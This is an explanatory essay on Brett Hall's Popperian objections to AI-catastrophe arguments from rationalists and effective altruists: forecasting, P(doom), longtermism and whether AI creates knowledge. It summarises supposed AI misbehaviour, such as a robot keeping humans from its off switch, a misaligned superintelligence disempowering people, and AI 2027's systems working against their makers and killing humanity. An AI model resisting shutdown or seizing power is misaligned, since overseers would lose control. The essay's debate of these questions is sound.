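# Brett Hall's disputes with rationalists and effective altruists over AI risk

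## Brett Hall, David Deutsch and the people they disagree with

Brett Hall is an Australian podcaster and science communicator who explains and defends the ideas of the British physicist David Deutsch. Much of his recent work is about artificial intelligence, particularly the claim that it may soon kill everyone. Hall thinks people arrive at that claim through mistakes about what knowledge is, how it grows and what probabilities can measure. His opponents are mostly rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good, often through quantitative comparison. Most of the dispute is about older questions in the philosophy of science rather than how well particular AI systems perform.

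### Hall's work

Hall released the first episode of his podcast, ToKCast, on 18 December 2018, according to *Brett Hall's site of essays, media, and blog*, an index of his output. He began by going through Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) chapter by chapter. By May 2026 the podcast had reached 262 episodes, and Hall was on chapter 13 of Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). In many episodes Hall reads passages aloud and comments on them. He also has guests, and in June 2021 Deutsch appeared for a series named "Questions for David".

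Hall has degrees in physics, philosophy of science, teaching and astronomy. The host of the podcast Do Explain introduced him as working with the investor Naval Ravikant on projects to promote Deutsch's worldview, and listed Ravikant's podcast alongside ToKCast as further listening. The two have found an audience even among their opponents. For example, one LessWrong reader began *Book Review*, a long summary of Deutsch's book, by crediting Ravikant and Hall's podcast as inspirations.

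In his book *The Farthest Reaches*, Hall applies one of Deutsch's concepts, explanatory universality, to education, IQ, immigration, mental illness and many other subjects. The applications are Hall's, and a reader can accept the concept without accepting them. One of the twenty chapters is about AI. It takes up about twelve minutes of the four-hour audiobook, less than half the time spent on immigration. Hall serialised the book on his podcast in September and October 2025. Its publisher is the press of the Conjecture Institute, an American non-profit that has Deutsch among its advisers and Hall as its only "Ambassador". The Conjecture Institute (2025) released the first episode of its own podcast on 24 May 2025, in which Hall interviewed the institute's president, Logan Chipkin.

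### What Hall takes from Deutsch

Deutsch is a pioneer of quantum computing, but his work relevant to these disputes starts from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper's critical rationalism holds that knowledge grows by guessing explanations and criticising them, not by deriving them from data or proving them probable. He described a cycle in which people meet a problem, guess at a solution, and look for errors in the guess by argument and, where possible, by experiment. Whatever survives raises a new problem. Observation serves only to find errors, so it can refute a guess but not support it. Critical rationalism rests on fallibilism, the view that any idea may turn out false, however long it has lasted, and that no authority or method can certify it.

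Hall holds to this strictly. The one-line summary of his 2014 essay is "You can't use evidence to support your theory." Years later, in notes to an episode about UFO reports, he allowed that "evidence for" a theory makes sense in one case, when the evidence rules out every rival.

If evidence never makes a theory probable, Deutsch needs another way to explain why we are right to prefer some theories to others. His answer is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if its details were changed, it would no longer explain what it was meant to explain. He contrasts this with the Greek myth of the seasons, in which Hades carries Persephone off to the underworld and her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, lets the earth go cold for the part of each year that her daughter spends there. The myth's explanation of winter depends on almost none of these details, and a different god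 with a different grievance would explain it equally well. A Greek who sailed to Australia and found summer there in January could have kept the myth by deciding that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself, to the south.

The modern explanation of the seasons cannot be changed so easily. The Earth's axis tilts about 23 degrees from upright relative to the plane of its orbit, and it points the same way all year. The northern half therefore leans toward the Sun in June and away from it in December, and the half that leans toward the Sun gets steeper light and longer days. If so, the southern half must have the opposite seasons. Changing the explanation to allow winter in both halves at once would mean dropping the tilt, which is also what explains northern winter. Deutsch points out that the myth was testable too, and it failed. He complains that this failure would have taught the Greeks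 very little, because they could easily have swapped in another myth. Here he adds to Popper, who put more emphasis on testability alone.

Deutsch also notes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the tilt theory began as an explanation of why the Sun's height in the sky changes over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, it explains the seasons too. He calls this capacity "reach", and Hall's book takes its title from the term.

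The arguments about AI depend mostly on Deutsch's claim about what makes something a person. A universal computer, given the right program and enough memory, can run any computation that any other computer can run. Deutsch thinks explaining has a similar threshold, above which a being is no longer limited to a fixed repertoire and can in principle create any explanation. He calls such a being a universal explainer, counts humans as universal explainers, and holds that this ability is what makes something a person. It follows that a machine might think faster than we do, or hold more in memory, but could not understand anything that we could not in principle understand, and that a machine which crossed the threshold would be a person.

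This is why the two sides often misunderstand each other about AGI, artificial general intelligence. Most AI researchers mean a system that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Deutschians, as people who follow Deutsch's development of critical rationalism call themselves, mean an artificial universal explainer. They don't think it impossible, and Carlos De la Guardia, a fellow at the Conjecture Institute, is trying to work out how to create one. But a system could match humans at many cognitive tasks without Deutschians counting it as AGI. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Deutsch for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, the first topic was whether AIs will be smarter than humans. Patel published a written rejoinder alongside the episode.

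Deutsch also holds that problems are soluble. He argues that if some change to the physical world were impossible however much anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and therefore itself a law of physics. So whatever the laws of physics permit, someone with the right knowledge can bring about. Kagach, in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, reasons that problems are soluble because the laws of physics are the only true constraints and knowledge is how anything else gets done. Problems are even desirable on this view, since a state without problems is death. Deutsch doesn't mean that things will turn out well by themselves. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's book of the same name, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) distinguished this optimism from the complacent sort and located it in a confidence in human inventiveness.

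The principle that problems are soluble does not guarantee that anyone will find the solutions in time. Deutsch accepts this when he blames the collapse of past civilisations on their lack of knowledge. A person can therefore believe that every problem with AI is soluble and still be frightened.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and the case for catastrophe

Both camps use the word "rationalist", which causes some confusion. The science journalist John Horgan (2025) explains in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* that RatFest, a yearly gathering for admirers of Popper and Deutsch, takes its name from rationalism. There the word means Popper's critical rationalism. From here on, "rationalists" means the LessWrong community. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, which tries to reconcile the two outlooks, compares Deutsch's ideas to an acid that can dissolve a whole worldview,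 especially one that contains Bayesianism, forecasting and unease about AI.

Rationalists treat belief as a matter of degree. Bayesian reasoning means giving beliefs numerical probabilities and revising them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. On the right, P(H) is its probability before seeing the evidence, P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

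Suppose someone gives the tilt theory of the seasons and the Demeter myth a probability of one half each, and then learns that Australia has its winter in July. The tilt theory predicts this, so its P(E|H) is 1. The myth fits either result, so suppose its P(E|H) is 0.5. P(E) is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the probability of the tilt theory rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. The myth becomes less probable because it would have fitted the opposite result just as well. So a Bayesian can say that Bayes' rule already penalises explanations that are easy to vary, and Yudkowsky has long argued that Popper's refutations are a special case of the rule.

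Deutschians have two answers. The rule only ranks theories that somebody has already thought of, so no amount of updating produces the idea of a tilted axis. And Popper pointed out that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. "The axis tilts" must be at least as probable as "the axis tilts by 23 degrees and always points the same way", yet scientists want the second. A Bayesian can accept both points, agree that hypotheses come from imagination and that we want informative theories as well as probable ones, and keep assigning numbers. The two sides still disagree about whether a number attached to an explanation measures anything. Hall is fairly precise about where his disagreement begins. In a September 2023 episode of ToKCast, he distinguished Bayes' theorem, Bayesian statistics, Bayesian reasoning and Bayesian "epistemology" (his quotation marks). Nobody disputes the theorem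 itself, which is a piece of mathematics.

Effective altruism overlaps with the rationalist community in people, funding and ways of thinking. Its characteristic tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Many effective altruists, but not all, are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important choices. When longtermists apply expected value to extinction, even small changes in the risk become enormously valuable. If the future could hold a trillion lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation.

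This reasoning influences charitable giving. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a prominent donor in effective altruism and AI safety, ranks extinction by AI first among his giving priorities. In April 2026 the podcast Doom Debates reported that his Survival and Flourishing Fund was giving out 20 to 40 million dollars.

The basic argument for catastrophe starts from the premise that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. It adds the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not make a system kind. Whatever a system's goal, it will do better with more energy, more knowledge and nobody in its way. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, concluded on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a very intelligent system will by default disempower any other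 intelligent things in its path. He used to illustrate this with a robot sent to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The argument does not depend on longtermism or on any particular number.

The remaining premise is that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all* (2025). The discussion covered the ideas that developers "grow" AI systems rather than craft them, and that training leaves the systems with drives alien to ours. A system is "misaligned" if its goals are not the ones its makers intended, and the fear is that a misaligned superintelligence would end humanity while pursuing something else, perhaps without any malice.

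Time pressure makes this worse. In a dialogue, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed about how hard the problem is, and Ngo thought the evidence of the previous decade suggested it was easier. Yudkowsky's best case was a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI and somebody must do something that stops the others from destroying the world. Saying only that problems are soluble doesn't answer his worry, which is about whether this one can be solved in time.

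Believers in the argument differ over how strong it is. P(doom) usually means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates and has debated Hall, put his at about 50 per cent in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, close to Yudkowsky's view as he described it. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, put his under 1 per cent. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, in June 2026, Shapira reduced his case to three claims: godlike AI is coming soon, we won't align the first such systems, and even if we did, what followed would be lethal. The third goes beyond the basic argument because it would hold even if the alignment problem had a solution.

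### The record of the dispute

Most of the dated record is one side talking about the other. On 6 April 2022 Hall released a ToKCast episode against thinking in probabilities, based on a talk by Deutsch, and ended it with his own thoughts about risk. On 14 March 2023 he spent about the first twenty minutes of a ToKCast livestream on a question about Sam Harris's podcast, on which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had discussed the trouble with AI. Neither Russell nor Marcus was on the livestream to reply. The people he discussed were also absent from the Bayesianism episode of 12 September 2023 and from his series on AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that, as the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises it, could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. His talk for RatFest, held in Philadelphia in late September 2025, was also commentary.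 On 13 October he released an extended version, ToKCast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), with about six minutes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* and about eight on Yudkowsky. On 11 December he released "OK Doomer!", a talk he gave to trainee surgeons in Sydney.

Hall and Shapira debated each other directly. Hall linked to the debate in his notes of 13 October 2025, and he does not appear in the Doom Debates episodes from 21 February to 24 July of that year, so it most likely took place between 24 July and 13 October. The social media exchanges that can be dated involve Hall's allies. On 25 September 2024, Shapira used part of a Doom Debates episode about disputes in his Twitter feed to answer Ravikant, who was not a guest. The links for Shapira's livestream of 22 May 2026, *Anthropic's New Hire Should Worry*, include one in which he tags Deutsch under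 the question "Is It New Knowledge?"

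## Whether the future of AI can be forecast or given a probability

Six weeks after *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out, Hall began a reply that ran to five episodes and about three and a half hours. The scenario describes how AI might develop up to 2030, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. AI systems take over coding at the leading American company in early 2027, then take over AI research, and within about a year are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company finds signs that its systems are working against it. In one ending, the company races on because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

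Hall's series ran from 16 to 29 May 2025, according to Play Podcasts' listing of *ToKCast* episodes. He credited Deutsch with many of the arguments and said the errors were his own. In ToKCast's notes to his RatFest talk that October, he complained that the scenario, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, simply assumes that AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning. One chapter of the talk is titled "Prophecy, Inevitability, Induction and Bayesianism". A former believer in AI catastrophe, who summarised the series for the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, and that a forecaster who admits to doubts only about the dates still treats the outcome as inevitable.

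The charge of treating the future as inevitable is a weak one against AI 2027 in particular. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he and his co-writers included two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were. The charge of prophecy, which comes from Popper, is more serious.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was writing against Marxists and others who thought they had found laws of history and could read the future from them. In outline:

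1. What people come to know has a strong influence on what happens to them.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who wanted to predict in 1900 that physicists would discover general relativity, and what it would say, would have had to state the theory, and so would already have discovered it. Hall discussed this in an August 2023 episode of ToKCast about one of Deutsch's papers. The episode's chapter titles include "Predictions are not always possible" and "The Content of Future Theories".

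Popper still allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and reserved the word "prophecy" for unconditional claims about where history is going. He thought long-range prophecy worked for the solar system because it is isolated and repetitive, and that societies are neither.

The usual reply is that people can forecast a capability's arrival without knowing how it will work. An investor in 1990 could sensibly have predicted that chips would hold many more transistors by 2000, without being able to design one. A Deutschian can answer that the trend held only because engineers kept solving new problems, and that it didn't guarantee they would solve the next one. That is true, but it shows only that such forecasts are fallible, which forecasters already admit. A better answer is that there is no trend to extrapolate for an ability nobody understands, but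 this applies only if creating explanations is a different kind of ability from the ones AI developers measure.

Popper's argument also counts against reassuring forecasts. If nobody can predict new knowledge, then nobody can predict that people will learn to control advanced AI before they learn to build it. The Effective Altruism Forum user who summarised Hall's views then predicted that AI will not cause long-term unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such forecasting is impossible.

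### How the 2021 and 2025 scenarios have fared

In the last part of his series, Hall brought up an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so it is a better test than AI 2027 of whether anyone can forecast AI. Clara Collier went through it with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

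He expected developers to spend over $100 million on training in 2023 and to earn it back. He expected the United States and China to start fighting over chips in 2024, but the fight began in 2022. He predicted that in 2025 making models bigger would matter less than letting them run longer before answering, and that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026. He was wrong that the chip shortage would ease, and that AI would produce so much propaganda that Western liberals and conservatives would end up using entirely separate technology.

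Kokotajlo's prediction about AI agents is the most useful one for judging Popper's argument. He correctly predicted that capable agents would arrive in 2025, but he was wrong about how developers would build them. He expected developers to train language models to play games, particularly Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they trained the models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also predicted that models would write "notes to self" as they worked, which researchers now call chain of thought. As Popper would have expected, he could describe this future technique correctly because he had already thought of it.

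One accurate scenario is a small sample, and people are more likely to remember the 2021 forecasters who turned out right. Kokotajlo told Collier he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. Scott Alexander announced the new scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote that the team did not expect to be as lucky again.

They have since marked their own work several times. The first round, in February 2026, covered predictions for 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these:

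| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

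Overall, they judged that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. By then they had spent most of a year pushing their own dates back, but they soon moved them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models and expected slower progress, wrote that the scenario had at first seemed far-fetched to them, but that a year later many of its specific predictions looked very close to reality.

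In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. They thought the section for early 2026, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. They thought the section for mid-2026 had been less accurate, because China's government had not combined the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario.

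Then the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that some company will have AI good enough to replace its entire human research staff in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

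Some of these grades rest on the team's own estimates, a few of which it has revised, but METR's figure came from outside the team. If forecasting AI were impossible in principle, nobody should have got this close. The two scenarios' forecasts have so far been better than Popper's argument would lead anyone to expect, at least in the strong form that Hall's summariser gave it.

The record doesn't yet cover the catastrophe in the scenario. Lifland told Filan that the writers forced themselves to pick specific goals for their fictional AI, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander admitted to doubts that superintelligence would automate the economy as fast as the scenario describes. The goals such a system would have, and whether anyone could correct them, depend heavily on what researchers discover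 about alignment before then. Popper's argument is much stronger against forecasts of those goals and their correction than against a forecast of revenue or coding ability.

### The quarrel over P(doom)

Lifland also explained to Filan that every detail he and his colleagues added made the story less likely to come true as written. This follows from a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

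A company could automate AI research in 2027 without China first stealing its model, so the two events together can't be more probable than the automation alone. Popper used the same rule to argue that bolder theories are less probable, and he concluded that science can't be a search for high probability.

Popper's rule is persuasive as an account of what scientists want, but it is less informative about P(doom). Somebody deciding how much to worry about AI is asking about extinction by any route, which is at least as probable as each of the stories that lead to it. So the rule is a good reason to doubt the details of AI 2027, but not to think that extinction is unlikely.

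In November 2024, the year before he debated Hall, Shapira argued about this with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments. Masrani did his doctorate in a machine learning laboratory that used Bayesian methods, and Chugg was working on a doctorate in statistics and machine learning. Both are happy to use Bayesian methods in engineering but object to treating them as a theory of what to believe.

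Shapira opened by asking Chugg and Masrani for their P(doom). Chugg declined because his number would change from day to day with a gut hunch that he wouldn't defend or bet on. Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Shapira then asked whether they would at least say if the chance of humanity's extinction or collapse within a century, from any cause, was above one in a million. Masrani said that numbers were meaningless here. Chugg was willing to talk about the probability of an asteroid strike, since astronomers have counts of asteroids and a physical explanation of how they move, but nobody has anything comparable for geopolitics.

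Shapira then tried asking without numbers. He said he felt as if he were walking on a rickety bridge, and asked whether theirs felt solid. Masrani said it did. Shapira asked him to imagine the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani agreed that he would not have said "solid" that night. Masrani was also willing to say how strongly he believed things and to compare one worry with another. He refused only to give a number, because he thought numbers lead people to compare things they shouldn't, such as a measured risk and a guess.

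This concession matters because a Bayesian can turn a comparison into a number. Suppose someone can choose between a prize if nuclear war breaks out this century and the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn. The Bayesian changes the share of red balls until the person no longer cares which bet they have, and takes that share as their probability of war. Masrani and Chugg can reply that people will answer almost any question if pressed, and that the answer measures the person's mood and not the risk of war. Shapira and Hanson have read the same arguments for years, and their figures for P(doom) are still far apart. We can see from the figures that they disagree, but we have to go back to the arguments to find out why.

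Whether one-off events have probabilities is an older question. If a probability is the frequency of an outcome in a long series of trials, a unique event has none. But Popper came to think that even a single throw of a die has an objective probability, which he called a propensity, produced by the physical set-up of the throw. On that view, extinction could have a probability even though it could happen only once, and the trouble with P(doom) is that nobody can describe the set-up.

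Shapira's best reply was that forecasts of one-off events can be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they gave a 70 per cent chance happen. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, can be tested in the same way, and Shapira argued that their prices are well calibrated. That would be very odd if numbers attached to unique events were meaningless.

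That seems right, and it refutes the claim that such numbers never mean anything, but the argument doesn't extend to P(doom). Forecasters build a record of calibration by answering many questions that can be settled within a few years. Extinction by AI is a single question, and if it happened, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast or collect on a bet.

Good calibration on other subjects has not translated well to AI either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. The heads of AI companies came closer but slightly overestimated it. This is a problem for Shapira, whose argument requires forecasting skill to transfer to AI. It also counts against dismissing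 the alarming forecasts as foolish.

### From probabilities to longtermism

The refusal to put numbers on the far future becomes an objection to longtermism once somebody multiplies those numbers by very large ones. The standard example comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 / 10^2, or 10^16, future lives. Now suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. The expected gain is:

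10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

By this calculation, a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom also considered a future in which minds run on computers, for which his figure was 10^52 lives. Switching to that assumption multiplies the answer by 10^36.

If mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000, a donor who spends $1 million on them saves 200 people. With 10^16 lives at stake, spending that money on extinction risk would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than 2 × 10^-14, or two chances in a hundred trillion. Researchers can test mosquito nets in trials, but no trial could distinguish a reduction that small from no change, or from a small increase in the risk.

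Masrani and Chugg made this objection in essays answering "The Case for Strong Longtermism" by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Chugg, who wrote as a supporter of effective altruism's ideals, argued in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* that arbitrary assumptions about the number of future generations protect the paper's argument from criticism. A defender can outweigh any evidence about the present by assuming more future generations.

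Chugg's second complaint was about error correction. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill suggested that people comparing actions could often begin by ignoring the effects in the first hundred, or even thousand, years. Chugg argued that people find their mistakes by looking at short-term effects, so a movement that ignored those effects would lose its means of making progress, including moral progress.

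In his own essay, Masrani also argued mathematically that no expected value over possible futures is defined, because there are infinitely many of them. This argument fails as stated, because mathematicians routinely define probabilities over infinite sets. The complaint about invented inputs does not depend on the mathematical argument.

Non-Popperians may also have reason to distrust the calculation. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that the case for longtermism relies on several substantial claims about the long-term future. One is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 1 per cent a century for ever, humanity could expect to last about another hundred centuries. With a billion people in each century,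 that is 10^11 lives, and Bostrom's tiny cut in the risk would be worth about a thousand lives instead of a hundred million.

Hall has written little about any of this. The shortened notes on Liveradious' *ToKCast*, which run from early 2024 to May 2026, never mention longtermism, effective altruism or expected value. The closest he comes is a June 2024 episode called "Rational Decision Making", which he describes in his notes as an overview of rational choice theory, Bayesianism and the misconceptions around them. The argument against longtermism is Masrani and Chugg's, though Hall may well agree with them.

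Effective altruists have replied that nobody who has to make a decision can avoid probabilities. If a precaution costs $1 million and the disaster would cost $1 billion, a government that declines to pay is acting as though the precaution would lower the chance of disaster by less than one in a thousand. That estimate is implicit in the decision even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down opens it to criticism, which Popperians should welcome.

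In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes that people make decisions by inventing new options and criticising them, which he thinks is better than choosing from a fixed list. Even someone who wants to maximise expected utility must first think up the possible actions and their consequences, and no formula does that for them. As evidence that deciding doesn't require probabilities, he offers Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess with a deterministic algorithm. Chess favours his argument because the rules fix what every move does. But he is right that a government that declines to pay for a precaution may expect to find a cheaper one, and in that case its choice doesn't reveal a particular probability. His method works less well when nobody can think of new options and someone has to act by a deadline.

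The other reply drops the huge numbers of future people and counts only those alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance that AI kills them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Shapira and Yudkowsky think the risk is far higher, and that the danger is near. The arguments about future generations in Chugg's essay do not apply to this case.

The case does need an argument that the risk is sizeable, though. Thorstad complains of what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which defenders of a dramatic view of the future answer criticism by saying that they need only a nontrivial probability of being right. Even a probability of one per cent is a claim about the world, and a critic may fairly ask where it came from. Masrani told Shapira that he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky and might have missed something, and asked to hear the argument for catastrophe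 from the beginning, one step at a time.

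## Whether AI can create knowledge, and whether it would be moral

Hall thinks creating explanations is a different kind of ability from the ones AI systems already have, which, if true, would make Popper's argument against forecasting much stronger. He and Shapira argued about this in a debate that Shapira released on 10 October 2025, with a title about whether AGI will cooperate with humanity.

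### The debate between Hall and Shapira

The debate lasted two hours and 38 minutes, with Shapira as both host and opponent. He introduced Hall as someone who agrees with Deutsch on 99.99 per cent of issues, and later called theirs a proxy debate because he couldn't get Deutsch and Yudkowsky to debate each other. Hall opened with about nine minutes on techno-optimism. They then spent two minutes on P(doom) and under five on the merits of Bayesian probabilities.

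Shapira next asked whether Hall would sign the AI risk statement, presumably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shapira then gave what he called his "damn good reason" for overseeing AI. According to his notes, they identified the crux of their disagreement 36 minutes in and then turned immediately to the difference between prediction and prophecy.

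The next 16 minutes covered a "David Deutsch CAPTCHA challenge". A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, so the challenge was presumably to name something that a person can do and an AI can't. Another half an hour was spent on what makes humans special, split into two parts by a segment on Deutsch's recent statements about AGI. Hall also reacted to the views of Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, who argues that human understanding cannot be a computation. Deutsch rejects that. He thinks the brain is a computer running a program that nobody has yet worked out, so his doubts about today's AI don't extend to machines in general.

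Hall and Shapira reached the orthogonality thesis only after an hour and 48 minutes, and discussed it for about eight minutes. Shapira then posed a hypothetical about a powerful AI data centre. The next part is titled "It is a dumb tool, easily thwarted", a quotation that evidently gives Hall's side of the argument. After that they argued over whether to think of minds as pursuing goals or as solving problems. Near the end, each man took an "ideological Turing test", trying to state the other side's position well enough that its supporters would accept it. The last topic was whether doomers are just pessimists.

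The argument about the data centre suggests why the two sides fail to address each other's points. Shapira worries about what a system could bring about, whatever is going on inside it, while Hall is confident because of his view of what the system is. Neither seems to have changed the other's mind much. Hall released a supplement to the debate three days later, and in May 2026 Shapira still summed up Hall's position on whether AIs create new knowledge as "no, they totally don't".

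### Hall's objection to Bostrom

The supplement was Hall's extended RatFest talk, episode 248 of ToKCast. In his notes, Hall also applies his complaint about Bayesian reasoning to "AI-Accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. He thinks they share the doomers' mistake about where new explanations come from, and he blames it on a field in which almost nobody considers the philosophy of science relevant. He spends about eight minutes of the talk on the philosophers of science Popper, Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos, and another nine on AI researchers' neglect of the subject.

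Hall has a point about Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an ideal Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for every possible world and picks the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run such an agent, and Bostrom presents AI research as a search for workable approximations to it. A Popperian will object that the agent starts with every hypothesis it will ever need, so it never has to create a new one.

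But Bostrom's argument for danger requires only a system that is very good at finding ways to reach its goals, whether or not it is a Bayesian agent. Developers also don't build today's leading systems as Bayesian agents. They train a neural network to predict text, then reward it for answers that pass some check. Given a hard problem, the trained system writes out an attempt, looks for errors, and tries something else. That looks more like Popper's guessing and criticism than like Bayes' rule. Hall could say that the resemblance is superficial, but he would then need a reason that doesn't depend on AI being Bayesian.

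### A tool or a person

Hall's and Deutsch's positions together imply that an AI system is either a tool or a person. If it only recombines what its makers and its training data gave it, it is a tool, and people can control it. If it creates explanations, it is a person, so it has rights and people can reason with it. This view rules out the AI that Yudkowsky fears, which is far more capable than people and cannot be reasoned with.

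The step from "it isn't a person" to "people can control it" is weak, and Deutsch's own philosophy provides a counterexample. He holds that biological evolution creates knowledge. The genes for an eye contain knowledge of optics, although evolution doesn't understand or explain anything. A virus isn't a person either, and the one that causes Covid killed well over a million people before the first vaccines came into general use. Hall can reply that people then produced vaccines because they can create explanations and a virus cannot. That is a good reason to expect people to eventually defeat something as limited as a virus, but a weaker reason to expect them to control a system that can also plan, write software and imitate people.

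It is also hard to tell whether a system creates explanations, because Deutsch doesn't think performance settles the question. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether the theory of universal explainers fails if some people can't do quite simple tasks, such as making sense of a driver's licence. Deutsch accepted that a person with brain damage may be unable to do even what an ape can. But if 24 per cent of a population fail at something, he said, the cause must be their software rather than their hardware, and the question is whether that software is conceptually ready for the new skill. On his view, someone can fail at a task and still be a universal explainer.

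Passing a test doesn't show that a machine can think, either. In the Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. In a 2023 interview with Lulie Tanett, *AGI (with David Deutsch)*, Deutsch explained why he thinks it is not a test at all. He had argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that we can credit a program with thinking only if we have a good explanation of how it produces its answers, since the ideas in them may have come from the programmer. This is reasonable, but it is awkward for a follower of Popper, because if neither success nor failure at tasks counts, it isn't clear what would refute the claim that today's systems are only tools.

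Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an answer in September 2025. He asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He said in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. Hall spent about five minutes on the proposal in his RatFest talk, and put a question mark after the words "A new test for AGI".

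The physics is the more useful half of this test, because a language model can already write a plausible account of why it chose a problem, whether or not it chose anything. Checking that account would require an explanation of how the system works. The test also doesn't help people decide when to worry, since a system could become very dangerous long before it solved quantum gravity.

### A disproof in mathematics

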